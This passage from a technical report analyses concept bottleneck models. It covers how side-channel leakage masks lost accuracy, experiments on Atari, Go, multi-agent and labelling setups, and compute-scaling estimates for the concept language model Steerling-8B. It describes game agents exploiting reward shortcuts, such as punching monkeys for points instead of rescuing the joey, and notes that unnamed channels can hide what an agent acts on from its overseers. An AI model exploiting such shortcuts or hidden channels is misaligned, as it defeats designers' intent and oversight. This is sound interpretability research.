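In a one-step task with rewards between 0 and 1, the two modes can differ in average reward by at most 1 − SIS, because they get the same reward wherever they act the same. The best policy through the concepts does at least as well as the bottleneck mode, so the side channel can mask a loss in average reward of at most 1 − SIS. Over many steps the limit is weaker, since one different action can change everything that follows.

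The score also needs a fair number of test cases. For a measured SIS of 60% on 1,000 cases, the paper's formula gives a 95% interval of about 56% to 64%, although the paper reports 58% to 62%.

Debot and Marra found that models trained only for accuracy relied heavily on their side channels, even on a task where the concepts were sufficient. The task was to add two handwritten digits, and the concepts were the digits' identities. A model with a neural network after the concepts could have been just as accurate without using its side channel, but ordinary training did not penalize using it.

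### What happens to accuracy when the leakage goes

Removing a leak and retraining shows how much of the loss in capability the leak had masked. Researchers have tried three main remedies, and the results differ largely because the remedies restrict different things.

*Minimal Concept Bottleneck Models*, the remedy of Almudévar and colleagues, penalise whatever an activation reveals about the input beyond its own concept. In symbols, the penalty is I(Z_j; X | C_j), where Z_j is the activation, X the input and C_j the true concept. Under the distributions they assume, this reduces to a squared distance, so training minimises

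task error + β · concept error + γ · Σ_j (activation j − target j)².

For a yes-or-no concept, the target is 3 for yes and −3 for no. In the four-box example, the last term would pull the scores for boxes 2 and 4 together, so the agent could no longer tell them apart. A larger γ makes the bottleneck stricter.

The method also adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each activation. If the noise stays on when the model is used and the activations stay near their targets, each activation can carry at most about 1.66 bits, by Shannon's formula for a noisy channel. This soft bottleneck could therefore provide the limit on information that the earlier caps on value depend on.

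The researchers compared the strictest setting with an ordinary concept bottleneck model on five datasets, each time leaving useful facts out of the concept list. They measured leakage as the average of the ratio above over the withheld facts relevant to the task.

| Dataset | Leakage, ordinary → strictest | Task accuracy, ordinary → strictest |
|---|---|---|
| MPI3D (object shapes) | 28.1% → 0% | 99.9% → 24.9% |
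| Shapes3D (object shapes) | 18.1% → 0% | 100% → 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 18.5% → 17.6% | 73.8% → 70.5% |
| CUB (birds) | 3.8% → 2.4% | 77.6% → 73.5% |
| AwA2 (animals) | 1.4% → 0.7% | 91.1% → 88.7% |

On the two sets of artificial images, the ordinary concept model appeared to lose no accuracy compared with a network without concepts, but leakage hid a loss of 70 to 75 percentage points. Models that pass on only yes-or-no values support this estimate, with accuracies of 24.2% and 29.7%. The losses are this large because the researchers made the answer depend on facts they had withheld, so the results aren't typical of concept models in use.

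On photographs, leakage appears to hide an accuracy loss of only 2 to 4 points, but this is probably an underestimate because much of the leakage remained. On CIFAR-10, leakage hardly fell, and one of the models with yes-or-no values scored only 62.3%. On birds and animals, the strictest setting also lowered concept accuracy by about half a point, which slightly inflates the estimate.

Even a small leak can greatly affect accuracy. With the mildest penalty on Shapes3D, leakage was only 2.5%, but accuracy stayed at 100%. With the next setting, leakage fell to 0.2% and accuracy to 32.2%. A developer therefore can't treat a low leakage score as proof that removing the remaining leakage would barely reduce accuracy.

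The regulariser in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* had the opposite effect on accuracy. It applies the information bottleneck objective to the concept layer, maximising

I(Z; C) + I(C; Y) − β · I(X; C),

where Z is now the network's internal representation and C the concept activations. On birds, the accuracy of the jointly trained soft model rose from 70.8% to 72.7%. Its *Oracle Impurity Score*, which measures how much the activations reveal about each other's concepts beyond what the true labels do, fell from 4.69 to 2.01. On aPY, a set of photographs of everyday objects and animals, accuracy rose from 79.7% to as much as 86.0%, close to the 86.6% of a network without concepts. The paper describes the gains in accuracy as "uniformly higher", but on AwA2 several models got slightly worse, by up to 1.3 points.

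These gains don't show that leakage can be removed without losing capability, because the objective rewards any information about the answer and penalises all information about the input, whether or not that information belongs to a named concept. In the four-box example, the leaky score carries 2 bits about both the input and the answer. With β = 0.5, the value used in the experiments, the last two terms give it 2 − 0.5 × 2 = 1, while a score that conveys only "even" gets 1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. The remaining term, which in practice rewards accurate concept predictions, barely penalises the leak if the scores within each group are very close together, so the objective can still rate the leaky code higher.

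The measurements in the paper fit this explanation. In some comparisons, the regularised models kept more information about the input than the ordinary ones. The Oracle Impurity Score can still fall, because it measures information about other named concepts but not task information that has no name. Parisini and colleagues also found this score less reliable than their own.

Debot and Marra add a penalty for any difference between the predictions of the default and bottleneck modes. They tested it on CelebA, a set of about 200,000 photographs of celebrities, with tasks such as judging whether a face is young. For models with a simple linear final step, the best accuracy was 84.94% without the penalty and 84.75% with it, a drop of 0.19 points. With the penalty, the largest weights moved from unnamed signals to concepts such as grey hair. However, the most accurate models trained with the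 penalty may still have used the side channel a little. Stronger penalties reduced this use further but also lowered accuracy more.

In the digit task, the tradeoff was much harsher for linear models. They were accurate only when they depended on the side channel, even though the concepts contained all the necessary information. As in the discussion of usable information, the reason is that a weighted sum of "even" and "greater than 2" can't identify the boxes at the ends of the row. The side channel supplies that combination directly. A fall in accuracy after closing a side channel may therefore mean that the policy is too simple, and a developer should try a more flexible one before concluding that the concepts are inadequate.

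### A concept model with no loss

*Concept Bottleneck Model with Zero Performance Loss* (Wang, Popel and Sulam, 2025) describes a way to turn a black-box model into a concept model without changing its predictions. The method maps the model's internal representation to a space of concepts and writes each prediction as a weighted sum of the concept values. The map is *invertible*, meaning the original representation can be recovered exactly from the concept values.

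In the simplest case, the black box computes its output as w·h, where h is a list of internal numbers and w a list of weights. If the concept values are c = Ah for some invertible matrix A, then

w·h = (wA⁻¹)·c,

so the new weights wA⁻¹ give the same output for every input.

Blackwell's theorem predicts this result. Each representation can be computed from the other, so each is a garbling of the other and they are equally useful for every task. This would be true even if the concept names were assigned at random. The four scores in the opening example also cause no loss, because each belongs to a single box, which makes them invertible.

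An invertible map can't remove information, so any information the black box had beyond the named concepts must still be in the concept values. The result therefore doesn't show that the concepts are sufficient for the task, and the method doesn't ensure that the model acts only on what they mean. The method may still be useful for explaining an existing model. Wang and colleagues report that it is more accurate than other concept models, gives comparable explanations, and lets people intervene on its predictions.

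### When the concepts are incomplete

If closing the leaks reveals a large cost, a developer can accept the loss, let some unnamed information through, or look for better concepts.

Accepting the loss of capability keeps the bottleneck's main guarantee, that only named concepts affect the action, but the loss can be large. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, trained bird classifiers with only 22 of the usual 112 concepts. A model with almost no leakage identified 47.6% of the birds correctly, compared with 73.3% for a model that also had 500 unnamed activations.

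Espinosa Zarlenga argues that real concept lists are nearly always incomplete, so a ban on leakage would make concept models too inaccurate to use. He calls leakage *benign* if it meets two conditions:

- *Sufficiency:* the unnamed part of the representation holds the information about the answer that the concepts lack.
- *Localisation:* the information about each concept sits in the part that changes when a person corrects that concept.

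Suppose the four-box agent receives "even" as a clean yes or no, along with a separate unnamed signal that happens to show whether the number is greater than 2. The agent then earns 1. If the predictor mistakes box 4 for an odd number, the agent names box 3, and a person who corrects "even" moves it to box 4. If the agent instead receives "even" as a score of 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.9, correcting it could erase the information about which even box holds the prize.

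To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training loss that measures the model's error when every concept has its true value. He proves that, under certain assumptions, minimising this term achieves sufficiency. He gives no such proof for localisation, but suggests that it follows because neural networks tend to learn simple solutions, and relying on the corrected concept is simpler than encoding it again elsewhere.

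The experiments give this some support. When concepts were missing, several leaky models hardly responded to corrections without the extra term, but with it they improved steadily as people corrected more concepts. The model with 500 unnamed activations also predicted its concepts about as well as the model with almost no leakage. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five largest weights in the two models' final steps. With the extra term, an average of 4.3 of the five matched, compared with 2.0 without it and 4.5 for two separately trained copies of the model with almost no leakage.

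This is good evidence that leakage doesn't have to make corrections useless, but much weaker evidence that people can understand the leaky model's decisions. Five large weights may match while 500 small ones jointly determine the answer, and the comparison doesn't measure how often they do. The accuracy gap suggests that they often do, since the leaky model is right and the other model is wrong on at least a quarter of the birds.

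The two sides also disagree about what a concept model should explain. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that when concepts are missing, even a model without leakage can only partly explain its predictions, so the more accurate model is the better choice. But if a model acts only on its concepts, a person who knows their values and the model's rule can work out exactly what it will do, including when it will be wrong, which nobody can do for a model with 500 unnamed inputs.

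Other researchers worry that leakage lets a model rely on misleading shortcuts, or makes corrections unreliable when conditions change. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts these concerns but sets shortcuts aside as a problem of neural networks in general. This omission is significant for agents, because exposing shortcuts is one of the main reasons to use a bottleneck. The Pong agent's habit of following the opponent's paddle was discovered because the paddle's position was a named input. An unnamed channel could have carried the same position without anyone noticing.

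Whether to allow benign leakage depends on what the bottleneck is for. It may suit a radiologist who wants an accurate model she can correct, but not a developer who needs to know that an agent can't act on anything its overseers haven't seen. Such leakage also makes the measured loss of capability useless as an estimate of the loss from relying on the named concepts alone.

### Teaching people the machine's concepts

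The remaining choice is to enlarge the human vocabulary. In the left-or-right version of the box task, adding "the box is at an end" removed the whole loss. People already understood those words, but a capable agent may use concepts that people don't have yet.

In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tested whether people can learn such concepts from the chess program AlphaZero. They searched its internal activations for concepts that affected its choice of moves, then kept only those that were teachable and new. A concept was teachable if another neural network could learn it from example positions and then play new positions better. It was new if it appeared in AlphaZero's games in a way that human games didn't account for.

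Four leading grandmasters then solved chess puzzles that illustrated the concepts, studied the moves AlphaZero had chosen in those puzzles, and solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four did better on the new puzzles than on the first ones.

The study had only four players, so it shows that people can probably learn something from a machine's concepts, but not how much or how reliably. The players were also among the best in the world at a game whose ideas people have studied for centuries, so teaching other people or using other tasks may be harder. They learned from example moves, without a name or definition for each concept. Finding better moves doesn't establish that they could check whether a concept is present, which a bottleneck requires. The study also didn't restrict AlphaZero to concepts that people had learned, so we don't know how much using such concepts would reduce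 the capability lost to a bottleneck.

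## Measuring the cost in game-playing and control agents

In games, most published comparisons of agents with and without a bottleneck show little or no measured loss of capability. Some would have shown little loss however bad the concepts were, so the design of the comparison matters as much as the result.

### Making the comparison fair

The bottleneck should be the only difference between the two agents. In practice, a fair comparison needs:

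- the same learning algorithm, training budget and effort spent on tuning for both agents
- the same source of observations and the same rewards
- the same rule for choosing actions during the test
- several training runs with different random seeds
- a task on which a blind agent does badly and the unrestricted agent still scores below the maximum
- a report of concept accuracy alongside reward, and a check for leakage

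The number of training seeds matters because reinforcement learning runs sometimes fail completely. In *LICORICE*, Ye, Milani and colleagues (2025) trained concept-based agents on a small grid game with moving obstacles. One of their comparison methods averaged 0.79 of the reference reward over five runs, with a standard deviation of 0.44. Four nearly perfect runs and one complete failure would give those figures. In that case, a single run would have shown either almost no loss or a total loss.

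The task must allow scores above the baseline because two agents that both win every game look equally capable, even if one would do better against a stronger opponent. One way to check a task is to include a bottleneck that ought to fail. In their study of narrow, unnamed bottlenecks, Todorov and Sabatelli plotted learning curves for one that was too narrow and one that was wide enough. If the agent with the too-narrow bottleneck had matched the unrestricted agent, the task couldn't have revealed a loss in capability.

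The choice of baseline determines which loss of capability an experiment measures. Espinosa Zarlenga built a black-box baseline with the same layers as his concept models and gave the concept labels no weight in training. Comparing the two isolates the effect of making the narrow layer match human concepts. To measure the capability lost to the whole bottleneck, a researcher also needs an agent without that layer.

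### Concept bottleneck policies in multi-agent games

Grupen trained teams of agents in Melting Pot, a collection of multi-agent games. In the cooking game, two agents fetch tomatoes, make soup and deliver it. Each agent observes its own position and direction, and a 5-by-5-cell window around itself. It uses these observations to estimate concepts such as where its teammate is, whether the teammate is carrying a dish and how far the soup has cooked, and it chooses its actions using only these estimates.

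The agents learned with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Training minimised

reward-based loss + λ · concept loss,

where λ controls how much accurate concepts count. The baseline was a PPO agent with the same network and no concept loss. Grupen tried nine values of λ from 0.01 to 10, with ten policies for each, and measured average reward over 100 test runs for each of five seeds.

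With λ at 0.5 or below, the concept-based agents could match the baseline in every environment. With λ above 0.75 their reward fell, and at 5 or more it dropped to zero everywhere except in the basic kitchen. This collapse was avoidable, because the concepts were the same throughout and a good policy using them still existed, but testing only λ = 5 might have made the concepts seem responsible. Grupen attributes the collapse to the concept loss dominating the updates, so that the agents stopped learning to earn reward.

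The match at low λ is harder to interpret because the bottleneck was soft and could leak information. Grupen tested for this in a game about clearing pollution and collecting apples, by replacing every concept estimate with the true value. Reward fell only slightly, which suggests a little leakage. In the basic kitchen, a version in which rewards couldn't shape the concept estimates also did about as well as the usual one. But that kitchen has a full set of ingredients and tools on each side, so agents can succeed without coordinating. A stronger test would use the kitchen with an impassable counter, where agents have to pass items across. Because the baseline had the same narrow layer, the experiment also doesn't show how much the narrowing itself reduced performance.

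### SCoBots on Atari

In 2024, Delfosse and colleagues tested their concept-based agents, called SCoBots, on nine Atari games. The SCoBots and the pixel-based agents used for comparison trained with PPO for 20 million frames, with three seeds each, and took no random actions in the final test. The researchers guided some SCoBots by removing concepts they considered irrelevant and, in some games, adding rewards for desirable behaviour.

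| Game | SCoBots, no guidance | SCoBots, guided | Deep agent | Deep agent, older settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 5,080 | 5,043 | 2,127 | 10,433 |
| Bowling | 107 | 137 | 102 | 51 |
| Boxing | 97.1 | 69.0 | 90.3 | 99.5 |
| Freeway | 32.8 | 32.9 | 33.6 | 33.6 |
| Kangaroo | 2,777 | 4,050 | 790 | 13,297 |
| Pong | 17.2 | 17.5 | 16.4 | 20.9 |
| Seaquest | 1,055 | 2,411 | 837 | 1,262 |
| Skiing | −23,004 | −6,530 | −23,004 | −22,983 |
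| Tennis | 2.4 | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 |

The paper describes SCoBots as at least on par with deep agents on every game. Most of the scores fit this, but the guided agent's 69.0 in Boxing doesn't. In that game, guidance removed the fighters' previous positions, so the agent could no longer tell how fast they were moving, which may explain the drop.

SCoBots' large wins over deep agents are less impressive than they look. In Skiing, the guided SCoBot, unlike the deep agent, received extra rewards for approaching the flags and for speed. Those rewards probably explain more of the gap than the concepts do. In Asterix and Kangaroo, the deep agent did far worse under the newer game settings than under the older ones. The newer settings make the game repeat the agent's previous action a quarter of the time, and the researchers also stopped clipping large rewards during training. They kept PPO's default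 hyperparameters for the deep agents but raised the learning rate for SCoBots fourfold. They ran SCoBots only under the newer settings, so it's unclear whether SCoBots would still beat a deep agent that had learned well.

The unequal inputs described earlier also favour SCoBots, because their object positions came almost error-free from the game's memory. The experiment therefore shows that an agent can play these games well from named quantities, but it doesn't reliably measure how much capability the agent loses by relying on them.

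### When lower reward means better behaviour

The Pong agent described earlier followed the opponent's paddle instead of the ball, probably because the ball flickers on the screen and the paddle was a more reliable guide. When Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from the agent's concepts, its score in the ordinary game stayed about the same (17.5 compared with 17.2). The corrected agent won by hitting steep shots that were hard for the opponent to reach. Scores in the ordinary game would not have shown the shortcut or the benefit of removing it.

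Correcting a shortcut can also lower the score. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to the top floor and rescue her joey, but punching monkeys earns more points than the rescue. Delfosse and colleagues added a reward for moving towards the joey, and the guided agent completed the level, while the deep agents and the unguided SCoBots did not. The deep agent trained under the older settings scored 13,297, more than three times the guided agent's score. If it earned those points by punching monkeys, as such agents tend to, comparing scores would make the agent that plays as the designers intended look much worse.

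### LICORICE and the supply of concept labels

Atari agents can read concepts from the game's memory, but in most real tasks somebody has to label them. An earlier training method, which assumes a label for every state, used between 1 and 15 million labels on the five tasks that Ye and colleagues studied. Their algorithm, LICORICE, needs far fewer because it chooses what to label:

1. The agent plays with its current policy and keeps a random sample of the states it visits, so that near-identical frames don't fill the dataset.
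2. Several concept predictors examine the sample, and an annotator labels the states on which they disagree most.
3. The main concept predictor trains on the labels and then stays fixed while the policy learns from its outputs.
4. The cycle repeats, because a better policy reaches new kinds of states.

The table shows reward as a share of what a PPO agent earned using perfect concept values. Concept error is the mean squared error for CartPole and the share of wrong values for the other tasks.

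| Task | Labels | Reward | Concept error | Reward with GPT-4o labels | Concept error with GPT-4o labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole from images | 500 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.25 |
| Key and door | 300 | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.83 | 0.31 |
| Moving obstacles | 300 | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.88 | 0.13 |
| Boxing | 3,000 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| Pong | 5,000 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.71 |

Ye and colleagues compare LICORICE with a reference agent that also acts on concepts, so their claim that it reduces labelling "at no cost to performance" accounts only for the loss from predicting concepts imperfectly. Any loss from concepts missing from the set would lower both scores. In CartPole and Pong the reference agent earned the maximum score, so missing concepts caused no loss there. In Boxing it scored 86 out of a possible 100, so missing concepts may have caused a loss that this comparison can't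 detect.

Concept accuracy should be reported alongside reward because, as the Pong results show, an agent can play well while a person reading its concepts sees mostly wrong values. With only 1,000 accurate labels, the agent earned 0.99 of the reference reward, although 65% of its concept values were wrong. With 5,000 labels from GPT-4o, 71% were wrong, but the reward was only 0.13. Similar error rates probably came with such different rewards because a ball position can take up to 176 values and a near miss counts as an error. A policy can learn to cope with small, consistent mistakes, but GPT-4o's were probably larger or less regular.

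GPT-4o dates from 2024, so its failures say little about how well current models could label the same games.

### PRISM and the opponent that a blind player can beat

Pravetz's system, PRISM, uses a different bottleneck. It first trains an ordinary agent and sorts the agent's internal representations of game positions into 64 clusters. A new policy then learns to act from the cluster number alone, which carries at most 6 bits. Pravetz tested PRISM at Go on a 7-by-7 board against GnuGo, an open-source program.

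An agent trained with PPO won 99.1% of its games with the bottleneck and 98.5% without it. An agent trained with DQN, an algorithm that estimates action values, won 64.1% with the bottleneck and 54.5% without. If the DQN result is taken at face value, the bottleneck raised that agent's win rate by almost ten percentage points.

Pravetz's explanation is that only the unrestricted agent was still making random exploratory moves during the test. Suppose two agents can both find the prize in the four-box problem every time, one of them using the concepts "even" and "greater than 2". If the unrestricted agent still picks a random box 10% of the time, it earns an average of 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.925, while the other earns 1. The measured cost is then −0.075, even though the bottleneck hasn't improved anything. Pravetz didn't check this explanation by repeating the test with exploration switched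 off. The unrestricted agent's results also varied a lot between evaluations, with a standard deviation of 12.8 points.

A bigger problem is that games against this opponent can't show how much capability an agent loses to a bottleneck. Pravetz trained a third agent to imitate GnuGo, and its clustering put every position it met during play into the same cluster. The bottlenecked policy therefore got no information about the board from its input, yet it won 98% of its games. This means no bottleneck has to lower the win rate on this task by more than two percentage points. Both DQN agents won far less often than that, so the gap between them comes from training and testing and isn't evidence about the clusters.

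The clusters also don't meet this report's definition of a concept, because nobody has said what property of a position each one stands for. Pravetz showed that they affect play by forcing the policy to use a different cluster, which changed its move in 69.4% of 2,500 trials. But any input that a policy relies on would pass that test. Repeating the clustering with different random seeds grouped the positions quite differently, with an agreement of 0.21 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is identical. Pravetz argues from a second measure, which gave 0.59, that much of the structure persists. Even so, someone who had worked out what one set of clusters meant might have to start again if the clustering were rerun.

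In *CBM-Bench*, Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026) propose better tests for image models whose concepts come without labels. The tests measure semantic coherence, which is roughly whether a concept's examples share a recognisable meaning, and visual polysemanticity, where one concept covers several unrelated things. Until PRISM's clusters pass tests like these, its results measure only the capability lost by passing on few bits, not the capability lost by making the concepts legible.

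### Sorting losses by cause

When a bottleneck reduces reward, there are three possible causes, each with its own test: the concepts omit something the task needs, the predictor gets the concepts wrong, or the policy is too simple to combine them.

| Cause | Change to make | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Policy too simple | Replace it with a flexible network and keep the concepts | Any gain was the cost of the simple policy |
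| Mispredicted concepts | Replace predictions with true values and retrain | Any gain was the cost of misprediction |
| Missing concepts | Add the suspected concept | Any gain was the cost of leaving it out |

In the earlier laboratory example, the agent with the concept "even" earned 0.4 because its predictor was wrong one time in five. A more flexible policy wouldn't help. Perfect concept values would raise its reward to 0.5, so misprediction accounts for 0.1 of the lost reward. Adding the concept "greater than 2" would then raise the reward to 1, so the missing concept accounts for the other 0.5. With real agents, the amount attributed to each cause can depend on the order in which the changes are made, since a simple policy may also cope worse with errors.

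The SCoBots experiments most clearly distinguish the effects of a weak policy from those of missing information. Delfosse and colleagues removed relations such as the distance between two objects but kept the objects' positions, from which the distances can be calculated, so no information was lost. Agents with a neural network did noticeably worse in only one of the nine games, while agents with a decision tree did worse in six. Networks can recompute the distances internally and decision trees can't, so most of the loss came from the type of policy. A developer who wants a readable tree therefore needs to supply more of the useful relations as named concepts.

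Errors in predicted concepts probably reduce an agent's reward more when they appear only after training, because an agent that encounters errors during training can adapt to them. Delfosse and colleagues trained network-based agents with a 5% chance of missing an object and a typical position error of three pixels, and only the Kangaroo agent did noticeably worse. Ye and colleagues instead added errors after training, changing each discrete concept at random with probability 0.2. Reward fell significantly, then recovered as they restored the true values one concept at a time.

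The best example of missing information is PRISM's failure on Breakout, where a paddle has to keep a ball in play. The PPO agent's reward per life fell from 15.1 to 0.3, the same as random play. Pravetz explains that the right move depends on the ball's speed and direction, which the clusters don't capture. The unrestricted agent played well using the same internal features before clustering, so those features must have contained enough information. Pravetz concludes that the method suits only games whose strategy is naturally discrete. But SCoBots receive each object's previous position and play Pong well, which suggests that including the ball's velocity might remove much of the loss. Adding velocity to the clusters would test this.

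A developer often doesn't know which concept is missing, so Skirzyński and colleagues deliberately leave out a known one in an artificial image-classification task about robots. One model encoded the missing concept, the shape of the robot's foot, but made little use of it. A separate classifier could recover the shape from the model's activations with 99% accuracy for robots with unfamiliar feet. Deleting a known concept from a game-playing agent would let researchers test in the same way whether the agent still encodes the concept and whether it uses it to choose actions.

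### How far the results carry over to harder tasks

The results from games are encouraging mainly because the concepts describe nearly everything that matters. In Pong, LICORICE uses seven concepts, including the ball's position and velocity and the paddle's movement, which together could carry up to 54 bits per step. These concepts barely restrict the agent, so the theory would predict the observed lack of loss. The information caps from earlier sections would be far too loose to show a loss here.

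Most harder tasks lack such a list. Delfosse and colleagues acknowledge that their object-based concepts don't describe the maze in Ms. Pac-Man, and that game wasn't among the nine they tested. A household robot would need facts about containers, grips and people's intentions, and it couldn't read them from a simulator's memory. In *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*, Balloch (2024) used recordings of robot tasks to train a model to predict concepts such as whether a mug is in the microwave. Its average accuracy was 91.9%. If a decision depended on ten such concepts with independent errors, all ten would be right only 43% of the time.

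Newer work has reached harder games by giving up named concepts. *Escaping Local Views*, from September 2026, reports competitive performance in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, where teams of units fight battles. Its agents learn their own concepts, each a list of numbers without a human label. Training rewards concepts that preserve enough detail to reconstruct what the agent observed, which works against restricting information. The method also adds an exploration bonus and a summary of the whole team's concepts, so comparing it with standard methods such as QMIX doesn't isolate the bottleneck's effect.

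These experiments make it plausible that a concept bottleneck reduces performance only slightly when a person can list the facts relevant to a task and a detector can recognise them reliably. They give little reason to expect the same when the list is incomplete. A more informative experiment would use a game like StarCraft to compare an agent restricted to named, hard concepts with an unrestricted agent that has the same team information and exploration bonus. Adding concepts in stages would then show whether the performance gap closes or levels off.

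## Measuring the cost in language models in units of compute

The basic measure of a language model's performance is its *loss*, which shows how badly it predicts text. For each *token* (a word or part of a word), the model gives every possible token a probability, and the loss is the average of −ln(probability of the token that actually appears). If a bottleneck raises the loss from 3.00 to 3.15, the numbers alone don't show whether the model is slightly or much worse. Researchers therefore ask how much more training compute the restricted model would need to get back to 3.00. They can also convert the answer into money, using the price of compute, and into months, using its well-documented growth over time.

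### Converting loss into compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. Estimating a compute multiplier takes four steps:

1. Choose several compute budgets. At each one, train unrestricted models of several sizes and record the lowest loss. (The same budget can train a large model on a little text or a small model on a lot.)
2. Do the same for restricted models.
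3. Fit a curve of loss against compute for each kind.
4. Pick a loss, and divide the compute that the restricted kind needs to reach it by the compute that the unrestricted kind needs.

Over a limited range, the curve is usually close to a power law, loss = a · C^(−α), where C is compute. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) measured α = 0.060 for ordinary language models in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. Suppose a restricted model has the same α but a loss 5% higher at every budget, such as 3.15 instead of 3.00. To match the ordinary model's loss, it needs m times the compute, where m^0.060 = 1.05, so m is about 2.3. Closing a 1% gap requires about 1.2 times the compute, and closing a 15% gap requires about 10 times.

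This shortcut works only if more training can always close the gap, which is false if the bottleneck adds some loss that training cannot remove. Suppose the unrestricted loss is 1.8 + C^(−0.15), with C in units of some small budget, and the restricted loss is 0.1 higher at every C.

| Unrestricted compute | Unrestricted loss | Multiplier for the restricted model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.80 | 2.0 |
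| 100 | 2.30 | 4.4 |
| 10,000 | 2.05 | 30 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.93 | 38,000 |
| Above 4.6 million | Below 1.9 | None is large enough |

A small, constant gap in loss can thus mean a compute multiplier that grows without limit as models get larger, so a multiplier measured on small models may be far too low for large ones.

### Converting compute into months

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes ln 10/ln 5 = 1.43 years, or about 17 months. A developer that spends as much as the leaders but needs ten times the compute to reach the same capability would therefore be about 17 months behind them in compute.

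Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold for annual growth in training compute, which makes the delay from a tenfold multiplier 15 to 20 months. The delay could get longer, because part of the growth comes from training runs that have lengthened 1.4-fold a year, and Epoch AI expects them to reach an economic limit of about nine months around 2027. If the rest of the growth continued unchanged, compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year and the delay would be about 22 months. Training methods also improve every year, and if the improvements help restricted models equally, the delay in capability is shorter than the delay in compute.

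### How Steerling-8B uses concepts

Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters from the company Guide Labs, is the nearest thing to a concept bottleneck among the models in this section. Like other language models, it is a *transformer*, a network that turns the surrounding text into a list of numbers h for each position (4,096 numbers in this case). An ordinary model then multiplies h by a table of weights to get a score for each possible token. Steerling first splits h into three parts:

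h = k + u + ε.

- k comes from 33,732 labelled concepts. Each has a value between 0 and 1 and its own direction, which is a list of 4,096 numbers. The model multiplies each direction by its concept's value and adds up the results.
- u comes in the same way from 101,196 unlabelled concepts, three for each labelled one, which the model develops during training.
- ε is the *residual*, whatever the concepts fail to reproduce.

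The output layer is linear, so each token's score is exactly the sum of contributions from individual concepts and the residual. A person can therefore see how much each concept raised or lowered a given token's score. The final model uses at most 32 labelled and 128 unlabelled concepts at each position, which keeps the list of contributions short.

No suitable library of concepts existed, so Madsen and colleagues built one. A language model attached about 500 million tags to 44 million passages, and software merged the tags into the 33,732 concepts. A smaller model then labelled all 11 billion passages of the training text. In a blind test, people rated how well a concept's name fitted the words most associated with it. The machine-written names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by other people. This is good evidence that the names are generally meaningful, though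 the test covered only a sample.

Steerling's training penalises wrong concept values and randomly drops the residual so that the model relies on it less. But when the model is in use, ε is defined as h − k − u, so the three parts always add up to h, and the output layer receives exactly what it would receive without the concept module. As with the invertible concept map described earlier, the split itself can't cause any loss. Comparing models with and without it therefore measures only the capability lost to the extra training goals, not the capability that would be lost by predicting text from concepts alone.

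Madsen and colleagues also report a "concept contribution" of about 0.88, which is the share of the total absolute scores that comes from concepts instead of the residual. This share includes the unlabelled concepts, so it doesn't measure how much a prediction depends on the labelled ones. The labelled concepts' values are also probabilities, which can leak information beyond what the labels describe.

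### Testing the small fixed offset

To measure the effect on capability, Madsen and colleagues trained two types of language model, each with and without the concept module. Autoregressive models predict the next token, while diffusion models, which include Steerling, fill in hidden tokens a block at a time. The researchers trained each of the four combinations at four compute budgets, with four to six model sizes per budget. They conclude that adding concepts shifts the scaling exponents by a "small, fixed" offset for each type, and that the capability lost to interpretability doesn't grow with scale.

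| Type of model | Loss exponent, without → with concepts | Fitted loss floor, without → with concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | −0.060 → −0.070 | 1.86 → 1.19 |
| Diffusion | −0.053 → −0.072 | 2.66 → 1.94 |

The loss floor is the level that the fitted curve approaches with unlimited parameters and data.

The exponents are steeper with concepts, so at face value the compute multiplier shrinks by 28% with each tenfold increase in compute for autoregressive models, and by 46% for diffusion models. It would eventually fall below 1, and concepts would then make the models better. Random variation in the fits doesn't explain the difference in exponents, because the 90% intervals of the paired exponents don't overlap.

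The fitted loss floors also favor the concept models, which is even harder to believe. Unavoidable cost is never negative, so adding concepts can't lower the true floor, yet the fitted floor falls by about 0.7 in both pairs. The fits also predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling, below the 2.66 they predict for an ordinary diffusion model with unlimited resources. Steerling's actual loss was 2.72.

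Madsen and colleagues suggest that the slopes are steep because the concept library is the same size in every model. The module therefore takes up about 89% of the parameters in the smallest model and 4% in Steerling. As a result, the smallest models with concepts perform poorly for their compute, and the curve falls too steeply as the module's share shrinks. The researchers treat this as a bias in the exponents. It also means that we can't infer what happens to the cost in large models from the small ones.

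The small-scale runs with and without concepts overlap over only a factor of ten in compute, although the range given in the paper's summary is three orders of magnitude. The runs with concepts go from 10^19 to 3.1 × 10^20 operations, about one and a half orders of magnitude, and those without concepts stop at 10^20. Steerling used 7.6 × 10^22 operations, but it has no matching model without concepts. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 operations, five million times the largest run without concepts.

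The prediction of Steerling's loss was off by 0.11, or 4% of the loss. The researchers count this as a success, but at the fitted exponent a 4% gap in loss corresponds to a factor of about 1.8 in compute. A forecast with this much error couldn't detect a compute multiplier below about 2, even if Steerling had a twin to compare it with.

A small cost is still plausible, because the design lets all of h through. By the paper's formula, the concept module adds only about 3% to the compute per token at Steerling's size. Labelling the training text probably took about another 2% of the training compute, assuming two operations per parameter for each token the labelling model processed. But the experiments don't establish that the cost is fixed.

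On seven benchmarks, Steerling averaged 51.6%, while six models of similar size from other companies averaged 57.8% after training on 2 to 16 times as much compute. After instruction training, Steerling averaged 33.6% on a different set of tests, while five comparable models averaged 45.4%. These comparisons can't show how much of either gap comes from the concepts, because the models differ in their data and training methods, and Steerling's first training run included little mathematics or code.

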